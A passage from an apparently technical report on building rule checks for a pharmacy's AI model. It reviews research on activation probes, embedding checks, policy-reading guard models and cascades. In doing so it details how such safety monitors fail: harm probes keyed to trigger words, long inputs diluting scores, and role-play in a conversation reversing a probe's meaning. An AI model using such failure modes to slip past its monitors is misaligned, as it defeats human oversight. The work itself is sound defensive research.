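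Counterexamples have refuted the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has its own direction. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral. A half-space can cut only one continuous arc out of a circle. If the circle were all the activations contained about the day, a linear probe could enforce "No deliveries at the weekend" but not "No deliveries on Mondays and Thursdays".

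The weak version is the claim that some features, though not necessarily all, have directions. It is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can change between layers or languages.

Lee and colleagues propose a claim that an experiment can refute. It specifies a model, a location inside it, a feature and a distribution of inputs. Let h(x) be the activation that input x produces at that location, and y(x) the feature's true value. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and offset b satisfy

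average of loss(W · h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where the average runs over inputs from the distribution and ε is the largest acceptable average error. For a yes-or-no feature, the loss can be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, which makes ε the tolerated error rate.

Changing any of the four can change the answer. A well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of test. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for whether a piece was black or white were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent reached 99%. So a designer who finds no direction for "a pharmacist has confirmed" might still find one for "this customer may have the answer".

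Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a feature is readable from whether the model uses it. A probe tests only whether the feature is readable. That is enough for checking messages, which requires a reliable signal but not an explanation of what causes the assistant's reply. However, a signal that the model doesn't use may be a by-product of the training examples, and so more likely to disappear on new inputs.

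There is little theory to guide the choice of layer. The proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem, so designers have to compare layers empirically.

### How training sets the direction

To see how a probe works and how it can go wrong, suppose an activation has only two numbers. A request for a dose adds (1, 0) to it, and a record of the pharmacist's confirmation adds (0.6, 0.8).

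| Case | Activation | Right verdict | Score with w = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | Allow | 0 |
| Dose only | (1, 0) | Flag | 1 |
| Confirmation only | (0.6, 0.8) | Allow | −1 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | Allow | 0 |

The simplest way to train a probe is to subtract the mean activation of the allowed cases from the mean of the flagged ones. The difference here is (1, 0) − (0.73, 0.53) = (0.27, −0.53), which points in the same direction as (1, −2). With weights (1, −2) and a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four cases correctly. Many studies instead use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights and an offset to make the training labels as probable as possible. It converts a score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so its default threshold is a score of 0, where the probability is one half.

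Now suppose the training examples include no confirmations. The means of the first two cases differ by (1, 0), and their midpoint gives a threshold of 0.5. The confirmed dose request scores 1.6, higher than the actual violation, and the confirmation alone scores 0.6, so both are flagged. The activations haven't changed, so a correct boundary still exists. The probe misses it because nothing in its training data showed that the second number mattered.

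Weighted sums can separate the two features in this example even though their directions aren't perpendicular. The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for the dose and 0 for the confirmation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) explain why in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. A feature's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the features' directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

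Models probably store far more features than they have dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a model needs to store m features if at most k are present in any text. If a probe can use any method to recover the features, on the order of k × log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If every feature must be readable as a weighted sum, the number needed grows almost with the square of k. Doubling the number of features that a text can express would then require nearly four times as many dimensions for equally clean readings.

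That result makes crowded inputs a concern for probes, but it doesn't rule out a probe for any particular rule, because the bound applies when all m features must be readable and the pharmacy needs to read only one or two.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful requests detect harm or just something that accompanies it in the training data. They took the last-layer activation of each prompt's last token in seven models from three families, and trained a support vector machine on these activations. A support vector machine is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Each training set paired a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of harmless ones.

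Accuracy was always above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections. The researchers then took probes trained on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and ran them on three new collections.

| Test collection | Contents | Correct verdicts across models and training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless only | 79% to 95% |
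| HarmBench | Harmful only | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench | Harmful only | 0.4% to 43% |

Three further experiments tested possible causes. A classifier that counted only words and short word sequences scored 84% to 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%, so the original task hardly required a language model.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt but kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites from two of the collections, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

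Finally, the researchers tested the probes on the safe prompts from XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Wang and colleagues give good evidence that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harm, but only weak evidence for their conclusion that this is inherent to probing.

The low scores on new collections are hard to interpret because each collection contains only one class. Accuracy on HarmBench is the share of its prompts that score above one threshold. A probe on the largest Gemma model flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. Those two figures are compatible with any AUROC from 0 to 0.90, because the HarmBench prompts could all lie just below the threshold or far below it.

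A badly placed threshold can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts. Setting the threshold too high would lower both rates, but it shouldn't reverse their order.

A difference in form would explain the reversal. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while the harmless ones from Alpaca were mostly instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench also consist largely of instructions. A probe that learned to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do very well on data like its training set, but it would miss most of HarmBench and flag some of the questions in Dolly.

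This fits the diagnosis of superficial learning, but it points to the training data as the likely cause. The failures persisted when Wang and colleagues tried logistic regression, a small neural network, other layers, and models without instruction tuning. But they trained all of these probes on harmful and harmless collections that also differed in form. Even probes on the first layer, which does little to combine information across words, scored 94% to 98% on data similar to their training data.

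The rewriting experiment has the same limitation, since the probes had never seen a harmless prompt in the style of the harmful collection. It also lacks a control in which GPT-4o rephrased the harmful prompts but kept them harmful. If the probes had allowed those as well, phrasing alone would explain the recovery. Some of the rewrites may also have been odd text, because GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sounded similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

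The warning about evaluation still holds. High accuracy on held-out prompts from the training collections is almost no evidence that a probe detects harm. A company that deployed one of these probes would also have blocked many harmless requests, whatever caused the errors.

The results don't show that the models lacked the information. Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. But asking may cause a model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't, so less information may be available to a probe on an ordinary conversation.

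### Controlled wording and changed models

Tsatsos avoided the main problem with that training data by using XSTest, which pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Its 450 prompts form eight groups, each containing safe prompts and unsafe ones with the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth.

The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 on this test, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. This suggests that when the wording reveals little about harm, activations still contain usable information that a simple text classifier misses. The probes did worse on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model.

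The study mainly aimed to test whether a probe still works after a developer replaces the model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs, a process called distillation. Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated.

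Distillation rotated the harm direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the effect wasn't specific to harm.

A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures movement along only one direction. Suppose the unsafe prompts lie on average 1 unit beyond the safe ones along that direction. If the successor rotates this difference by 30 degrees, the gap along the probe's direction is still cos 30° ≈ 0.87 units. The rest of the difference is at right angles to that direction, so it doesn't affect the score. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, slightly more than the angles alone would predict.

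The thresholds held up much less well. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. Even without a change of model, a probe whose threshold was set on XSTest missed most of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. If the pharmacy upgraded its assistant, it might be able to keep the probe's weights but would have to set the threshold again using newly labelled messages.

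### Longer inputs and changing conversations

In Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini, performance depended heavily on how token scores were turned into a verdict. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and conversations, including harmless security questions and requests for cyberattacks, then tested them on much longer inputs. They set each threshold to keep false alarms on ordinary traffic very rare, so the error rates below depend on that choice as well as on the quality of the probe.

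| Classifier | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attack requests missed | Long inputs with an attack request missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 16.8% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected non-linear probe | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

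The first two rows use the same training method and differ only in how they combine the token scores. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the harmful ones in a similar way. In an input that long, a 100-token request makes up one part in 9,000 of a plain average, so the near-total failure in the first row doesn't show that the harmful direction disappeared in long inputs.

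Using the highest score causes the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, 900,000 harmless tokens would trigger the check 59% of the time. One experimental design that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs.

No method did best on every kind of input. The running average worked well on long inputs but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 8% for the plain average. The plain average, however, missed 63% of the conversations that became harmful over several turns. Training on long inputs cut one probe's miss rate on them from 88% to 1.3% but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe came close to that rate without training on long inputs, by taking the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens.

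A conversation can also change what a direction measures. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. The probe's scores reversed, so false answers now scored as true. Scores from a probe for ethical answers also reversed.

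Those probes may have been detecting which answer the model was about to give. To rule that out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the resulting truth direction no longer reversed under that instruction. They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the assistant began making claims about chakras and described itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. A story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

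This is a problem for the argument that activations are better because they reflect the whole conversation. The pharmacy needs its record to change the activation, but it doesn't want a role-play about pharmacists to change what the probe's score means. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test a probe for harmful requests or for a written rule, so nobody knows how often this would happen with such a probe. The pharmacy should include long conversations in its tests even if its probe works well on single messages.

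### More than one direction

The evidence so far concerns single boundaries for harm. Studies of refusal suggest that behaviour that looks uniform from outside may involve several directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found refusal associated with cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. A five-dimensional cone of this kind contains every weighted sum of five perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. The fit worsened as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in smaller models.

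A single weighted sum may summarize such a cone poorly. The direction through its middle has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of the five edges. If different kinds of request moved the activation along different edges, a probe along the middle would detect less than half of each movement. Using one probe for each kind of request would avoid that loss. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them non-linearly. Two probes with perpendicular weights may therefore respond to the same underlying process.

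Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance. For each kind, they averaged the activations for at least 32 prompts that called for it and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. Pairs of the resulting directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

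Most of the directions start from the same point, the mean of a shared set of harmless prompts. If the means for two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from that point, the three points form an equilateral triangle and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. The typical cosines therefore suggest that different kinds of refusal are about as far from each other as they are from the harmless prompts. Differences in topic between the prompt sets may account for some of that distance. Estimating each mean from a few dozen prompts also adds noise, which tends to make the directions look less alike.

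A refused request isn't always harmful, and harmfulness and refusal appear to have different directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with that at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that end the user's turn.

Harmful requests clustered together at the end of the instruction, even when the model didn't refuse them. By the end of the prompt, the model's refusals determined the grouping instead, so refused requests clustered together even if they were harmless. The harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine of only about 0.1, according to conference slides by Zhao and colleagues.

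Moving a probe by a few tokens can therefore change what it detects, and so can changing the labels it is trained on. If the pharmacy labelled its training messages by whether the assistant had refused them, the probe would learn to predict the assistant's refusals, including any caused by general caution about medicines. The labels have to come from people applying the pharmacy's rule.

A companion post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Joad and colleagues' low cosines don't necessarily contradict the finding about refusal, because their eleven categories go well beyond safety risks, and the safety categories resembled one another more. The two studies also chose their prompts differently, so their cosines aren't directly comparable.

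The variation in harmfulness directions matters more for a written rule, because it suggests that a probe for general harm could miss much of what distinguishes one category from another. But Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters that performed about as well as the guard model Llama Guard 3, so a general signal can still be useful.

### From "harmful" to a written rule

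A probe for harm and a probe for the pharmacy rule involve different claims, even if they use the same model and layer. Lee and colleagues' definition makes the differences explicit.

| Part of the claim | Probe for harmful requests | Probe for the pharmacy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Most people or moderators would call the request harmful | The rule forbids answering the request as asked |
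| Inputs | Prompts from public benchmarks | This pharmacy's messages, with its records |
| Location | Often the end of the prompt | A token after both the record and the message |
| Tolerated error | One rate for all topics | Separate rates for confirmed and unconfirmed requests |

Success on the first claim therefore doesn't establish the second. Most people wouldn't call the question "What is the right dose of my blood thinner for this evening?" harmful, but the rule forbids answering it without confirmation. A perfect harmfulness probe would allow it with or without confirmation.

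The most encouraging evidence for a rule-specific boundary comes from Gemini. Attack requests and harmless security questions share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but the simple linear probe classified more than 85% of each correctly when the inputs were short. Experts had chosen and labelled both kinds of example, and the training data included both. This suggests that a linear boundary can separate cases within a topic if the training data contains close cases on each side. But the two kinds of example still differed in what the user was asking for, and none included a separate fact that changed the correct classification.

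An uncommon condition may be harder for a linear probe to detect than a common concept. Lee and colleagues describe research in which a model linearly represented relations between things that often appear together in training data, such as countries and their capitals. It did not do so for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learned both kinds of relation well. Harmful requests are common in training data, and developers train chat models specifically to respond to them, but neither is true of a pharmacy's own confirmation procedure. The assistant might therefore apply the rule correctly when its instructions include it, even if no linear probe can detect the verdict.

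The pharmacy could test this by pairing each dose request with two records, "The pharmacist has confirmed this prescription" and "The pharmacist has not confirmed this prescription". As in the negation test, training and testing would use different medicines, but they would also use different wordings of the records. Pairing harmless questions with each record would show whether the probe had learned to flag every unconfirmed prescription, whatever the question.

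A text-only classifier should be evaluated on the same test. If it did equally well, the probe's success could come from the word "not" in the record. A second probe, trained only to detect dose requests, would help locate any failure. If the dose probe worked and the rule probe didn't, the rule probe would be failing to detect the condition, which the pharmacy already has in its database.

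## Repairing a region that fails and deciding what it may enforce

If a region fails these tests, the pharmacy can retrain the encoder, change how the check scores a message, or have a language model read the rule and apply it. A retrained encoder runs as fast as the original, scoring by token-by-token comparison takes somewhat longer, and a language model takes longest. The pharmacy should first try resetting the threshold on fresh messages and adding training examples near the boundary, because these add almost no time per message. None of these repairs supplies missing facts, so a check that never receives the pharmacist's record will still get the exception wrong.

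### Retraining the encoder

The direct way to repair an encoder that ignores "not" is to train it on examples where the word matters. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite about 31,000 sentences in six ways. Four of the rewrites negate the sentence, using a negated verb ("is not flying"), a word such as "no" or "never", a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", or an opposite ("is grounded"). The other two hedge it, as in "is reportedly flying". The researchers then trained the MPNet encoder to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions than to its negated ones. They compared the result, HedgeMPNet, with the original and with NegMPNet, an earlier attempt to repair the same encoder using about 80,000 pairs from negation datasets.

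| Test | MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance is 25) | 8 | 18 | 41 |
| ExcluIR (chance is 50) | 69 | 47 | 73 |
| General classification | 65 | 71 | 70 |
| General search | 43 | 36 | 36 |
| General clustering | 44 | 38 | 37 |
| General sentence similarity | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

HedgeMPNet improved on both negation benchmarks, while NegMPNet got much worse at exclusions. Truong and colleagues credit the variety of negations in their training set, since earlier sets mostly added "not" to the main verb. The largest losses on general tasks were in search and clustering (grouping similar texts), at about seven points each. Classification, the closest of these tasks to a region check, improved, but much of the gain came from judging whether texts such as reviews are positive or negative.

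The hedged examples could cause problems for a rule about obligations, because the list of hedging words behind the prompts includes "should", "must" and "may". Training can therefore pull the embeddings of a sentence and its "should" version together. In Frias's audit, weakening "must" to "should" was already the hardest edit for a similarity check to detect. A pharmacy whose assistant has to say "must" would need to train on such pairs as opposites.

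Ralev, Baral and colleagues report a larger loss in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They trained four encoders on search questions and answers, once in the usual way and once with near-misses making up 19% of the training set. A near-miss has almost the same words as the original but a different meaning, because of a negation, a reversed spatial relation or swapped roles ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog"). On search tasks that were new to both versions, adding near-misses lowered the main score by 8% to 9% for the three small encoders and by 40% for the larger one. Adding them did move negated and spatially reversed sentences further from the originals, but sentences with swapped roles still didn't separate clearly.

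The score fell for all four encoders, and HedgeMPNet's search score was also 17% below MPNet's, so noticing small edits probably does conflict with grouping texts by topic. But the conflict has not been shown to be unavoidable. The theoretical argument that it is relies on Kang and colleagues' proof, which has a gap in its treatment of negation. The experiment tested only one training recipe, with a single proportion of near-misses and runs of about four minutes. The drops ranged from 8% to 40%, which looks more like the result of a procedure that suits some encoders badly than a fixed loss.

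In each near-miss example, the recipe also used the original itself as the close text, meaning the text the encoder had to keep near the original. An encoder can satisfy that by reacting to every change in wording, including harmless ones, which would directly damage search. Truong and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of close texts matters. On a smaller set of search tasks, MPNet scored 48.5. Training it on their negations, with close texts from an existing dataset, lowered the score to 30.9. Using hedged rewrites as the close texts instead gave 34.6, and also raised the NevIR score from 36 to 41. A better recipe might reduce the loss further.

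The pharmacy can keep the original encoder for its search page and use the retrained one only for the check, which adds one embedding per message. A fall in search scores may still mean that different wordings of one request are now farther apart in the embedding space, so the pharmacy should repeat both its rewording test and its negation test after any retraining.

### Reweighting the embedding

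*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) leaves the encoder unchanged and multiplies each dimension of its output by a fixed weight. To set the weights, Cao uses triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, and calculates how much each dimension contributes to making the paraphrase more similar to the sentence than the negation is. Cao then scales these contributions so that the largest is 1, and gives each dimension a weight proportional to eᵃᵛ, where v is its scaled contribution and a is a constant chosen on the training data.

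For example, suppose a sentence has the vector (3, 3, 1), its paraphrase (3, 0, 1) and its negation (3, 3, −1). The first number reflects the topic, the second the wording and the third the negation. The sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its paraphrase and 0.89 with its negation, so the negation wrongly scores higher. With a = 1, the three weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.03 : 0.74. The paraphrase's similarity rises to 1.00, while the negation's stays at about 0.89. Reweighting helped here by discounting the wording.

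Across ten encoders, weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy at choosing the paraphrase over the negation by about 4.5 points and lowered the correlation with people's similarity ratings by about one point. SemAntoNeg is a harder benchmark that combines negations with opposites and offers three choices. The weights from simple negations raised the average accuracy of eight recent encoders on it only from 59% to 61%, but weights learned from 200 of the benchmark's own examples raised it to 74%. As with retraining, the examples have to resemble the negations that customers will use.

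Reweighting is a repair for similarity guardrails, which have no adjustable weights of their own. It adds little to a trained half-space, because multiplying by Cao's weight and then by a learned weight is the same as multiplying once by a different learned weight.

### Comparing texts token by token

A token similarity map keeps more detail than one vector per text. It is a grid with a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other, and each entry is the cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors. With idealised values, the map for "Stop warfarin, start digoxin" and "Start warfarin, stop digoxin" might look like this:

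| | Start | warfarin | stop | digoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **warfarin** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **start** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **digoxin** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |

The usual late-interaction score, MaxSim, averages the highest value in each row. Every row contains a 1, so these two instructions score 1, as if they were identical. The positions of the 1s still distinguish them, because the 1s would all lie on the diagonal for identical texts and two of them are off it here.

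Real token vectors depend on the surrounding words, so the matches would be less exact, but Ralev and colleagues found the same problem in practice. MaxSim improved the ranking of search results but gave near-misses scores close to those of identical texts. They also trained verifiers, small networks that take the whole map as input, including the positions. The best verifier, a tiny Transformer (the kind of network that language models use) trained together with the encoder, gave near-misses much lower scores. The added computation is manageable because ordinary cosine similarity first selects 100 candidates, and the verifier examines only those.

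The near-miss results include the verifiers' low scores for near-misses but not their scores for paraphrases, and the test sentences came from the same generator as the training sentences. A verifier that rejected everything except near-copies would do well on this test. The best verifier also improved search rankings, so it is unlikely to be that strict, but Frias's failed repairs are a reason to test it on paraphrases and near-misses from another source.

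A verifier also has a narrower task than a rule check, because it only checks whether two texts mean the same thing. A good verifier would reject a match between the digoxin request and a stored request about warfarin, so a deny list that relied on it would miss the violation. Verifiers suit rules that require two texts to have the same meaning, such as a rule that an AI agent's rewritten instruction must match the original, or that a reply must match pharmacist-approved wording.

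### Giving the rule to a model that reads it

A language model can take the rule's text as input along with the message, so changing "unless" to "if" can change the verdict without any new labelled cases. The simplest version puts the policy into the instructions of a general-purpose model. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *The AI Agent Code of Conduct*, built such guards for a human-resources assistant and a security-operations assistant. One language model extracted rules from each system's design documents, and another checked that the extracts were faithful quotations. Security engineers reviewed the prompt made from the rules and some examples. The guard returns "valid" or "invalid" with a reason, and ordinary code then allows or blocks the message.

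GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right on 68% to 73% of test cases, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters was right on 59% to 66%. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so its margin of error is about nine points. Extracting the rules was harder than enforcing them. The best model found 53% of the requirements engineers had identified in the human-resources documents and 19% of those in the security documents. A guard can't enforce a rule missing from its prompt, so the pharmacy should write the policy itself.

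Developers have trained some models, including DynaGuard and OpenAI's publicly downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard models, specifically to apply whatever policy they receive. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take time to reason in words about the policy before giving a verdict.

*LPG* (Latent Policy Guardrail) is designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. A large teacher model writes an analysis of the user's intent, then one of the relevant policy items, then a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". The smaller guard learns to replace the two analyses with ten latent tokens, which are vectors instead of words. Four are for intent and six are for policy. The guard produces each one by passing its last-layer activation through a small network, then takes the result as its next input. Training pushes the guard's activations at the start of the verdict to match those that follow a full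 written analysis. Without this matching, accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 20 points.

The next table gives each guard's accuracy on two benchmarks and its average delay when handling one case at a time. The modified DynaBench shuffles some policies and removes the violated rule from others, which changes the correct verdict.

| Guard | GuardSet-X | Modified DynaBench | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
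| Qwen3-4B, direct verdict | 76% | 63% | 0.24 s |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in words | 77% | 65% | 8.4 s |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81% | 59% | 0.23 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82% | 72% | 1.3 s |
| LPG-4B | 97% | 72% | 0.75 s |

LPG was 11 times as fast as the model that reasoned in words, and more accurate. Most of its lead over the other guards comes from GuardSet-X, and its training data included 7,491 cases from that collection, so the lead is less general than it looks. On a benchmark of web agents' actions that was new to both LPG and DynaGuard-4B, LPG had an F1 of 78 and DynaGuard-4B had 77, while GPT-4o had 88. The latent tokens added about four points on DynaBench, where a version without them scored 68%.

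All of these guards are slower than checking a region. In Uehara and colleagues' experiment, a half-space check took 0.18 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the shortest delay in the table, though the task was different.

### Errors of models that read the rule

A guard model can be given a policy and still not follow it. *LPG* describes a test that takes a case that breaks a rule, deletes only that rule from the policy and checks whether the verdict changes to "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave the right answer in 36% of cases and enforced the deleted rule in the rest. Qwen3-4B scored 82% with reasoning and 64% without it, but the 64% may overstate how well it follows the policy, since it missed most violations even when the rule was present.

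The order of the rules also affected verdicts. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on GuardSet-X fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers rearranged the policy lists.

Single words in a policy can also mislead a model. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday statements that impose no obligation and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original statements and 98% of the altered ones as expressing an obligation. On a scale from 0 to 5, its average rating rose from 0.1 to 4.9, while people's ratings rose only from 1.9 to 3.3.

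The wording of the question probably caused some of this, because it asked whether the sentence was "deontic", a technical term that arguably covers any sentence containing "must". When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o's rate for everyday statements fell to nearly zero, though some other models were still influenced by the keyword. Keeping the original question but adding four solved examples and an instruction to reason reduced the average rate across six models from 88% to 28%.

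The pharmacy would run this risk if it pasted its staff handbook into a guard's prompt. "Customers should take warfarin at the same time each day" is advice, but a guard might enforce it as a rule. Listing the binding rules separately avoids the problem.

Conditional obligations cause a different kind of error. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used the Wason selection task, a puzzle from psychology. The rule might be "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", with cards for blood, no blood, gloves and no gloves. The solver has to choose the two cards that could reveal a violation, "blood" and "no gloves".

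Among models that reason before answering, gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 puzzles of this kind, and two Qwen3 models solved 98% and 99%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved only 67.5%. On rules without a negation, it chose the equivalent of the "gloves" card 45% of the time. Abe and colleagues found that when models erred, they generally favoured cards that repeat the rule's words, whether or not the rule negates them, much as the encoders favour shared wording. Two solved examples in the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's score to 91%.

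OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models from these two gpt-oss models, so a pharmacy choosing the smaller safeguard model should test it on conditional rules before using it. But the puzzle is only an indirect test of a guard, because a guard judges one complete case and doesn't have to work out which missing facts matter.

### Translating the rule into logic

If a program can check every condition, a formal rule gives exact and instant verdicts. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, translate legal provisions into a logic that contains obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and that allows one rule to override another. In that style, the pharmacy's chain of exceptions for a message that asks for a dose has five rules:

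1. It is forbidden to give the dose.
2. If a pharmacist has confirmed the prescription, it is permitted.
3. If the customer is pregnant, it is forbidden.
4. If a specialist has approved the dose, it is permitted.
5. If the manufacturer has recalled the batch, it is forbidden.

Each rule overrides the ones above it, so adding an exception takes one more line. Encoding that exception in a half-space would require a larger weight and leave a smaller margin.

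Horner and colleagues tested language models on part of Australia's consumer code for telecommunications. The best versions reproduced 69% of the rules in an expert translation, with matching conditions and conclusions, and no model confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition. Not all of the remaining 31% are mistakes, because experts also translate the same rules differently. In an earlier experiment they describe, three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of copyright law, and only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, 26% to 53% matched. So someone with authority over the pharmacy's rule has to approve one translation.

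The formula still requires a test for whether a message asks for a dose, and a region can provide it. The pharmacy's database supplies the confirmation, and code combines the two. The region then doesn't have to encode the "unless", only the topic, which is the use of regions best supported by evidence. However, it still has to distinguish "Tell me" from "Do not tell me".

### Letting the region choose what a slower judge reads

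A region and a policy-reading guard can also work as a cascade, in which the region checks every message and the guard reads only those the region flags. Suppose 1,000 of the pharmacy's 1,000,000 messages break the rule, and the region catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages.

| | Breaks the rule | Doesn't break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
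| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 8.3% of the flagged messages are violations, so blocking every flagged message would turn away 11 legitimate customers for every violation stopped. The region is far more useful as a filter for choosing which messages to check, because violations are 83 times as common among the flagged messages as in all traffic. At LPG's average speed, processing all the messages would take 208 hours, while processing only the flagged ones would take a little over two.

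Suppose the guard catches 95% of the violations it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages. It then blocks 855 violations and about 200 harmless messages, so 81% of the blocks are correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A customer who calls the liquorice drops lethal might mislead both, and then more harmless messages would be blocked.

The guard reads only the messages that the region flags, so it cannot catch the 100 violations that the region missed. The guard's own errors bring the total missed to 145. The pharmacy can lower the region's threshold to miss fewer. If the region then caught 99% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of other messages, it would miss 10 violations, but the guard would have to read about nine times as many messages.

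Estimating how many violations the region misses is also difficult. About 1 in 9,900 unflagged messages breaks the rule, so a random audit of 10,000 has a 36% chance of finding none. Auditing messages just below the threshold finds more violations per message, but it misses those far below it.

Kramár and colleagues trace the idea of a first stage that uses little compute and rejects most harmless cases to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. The best-documented cascade for a current assistant is Anthropic's, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

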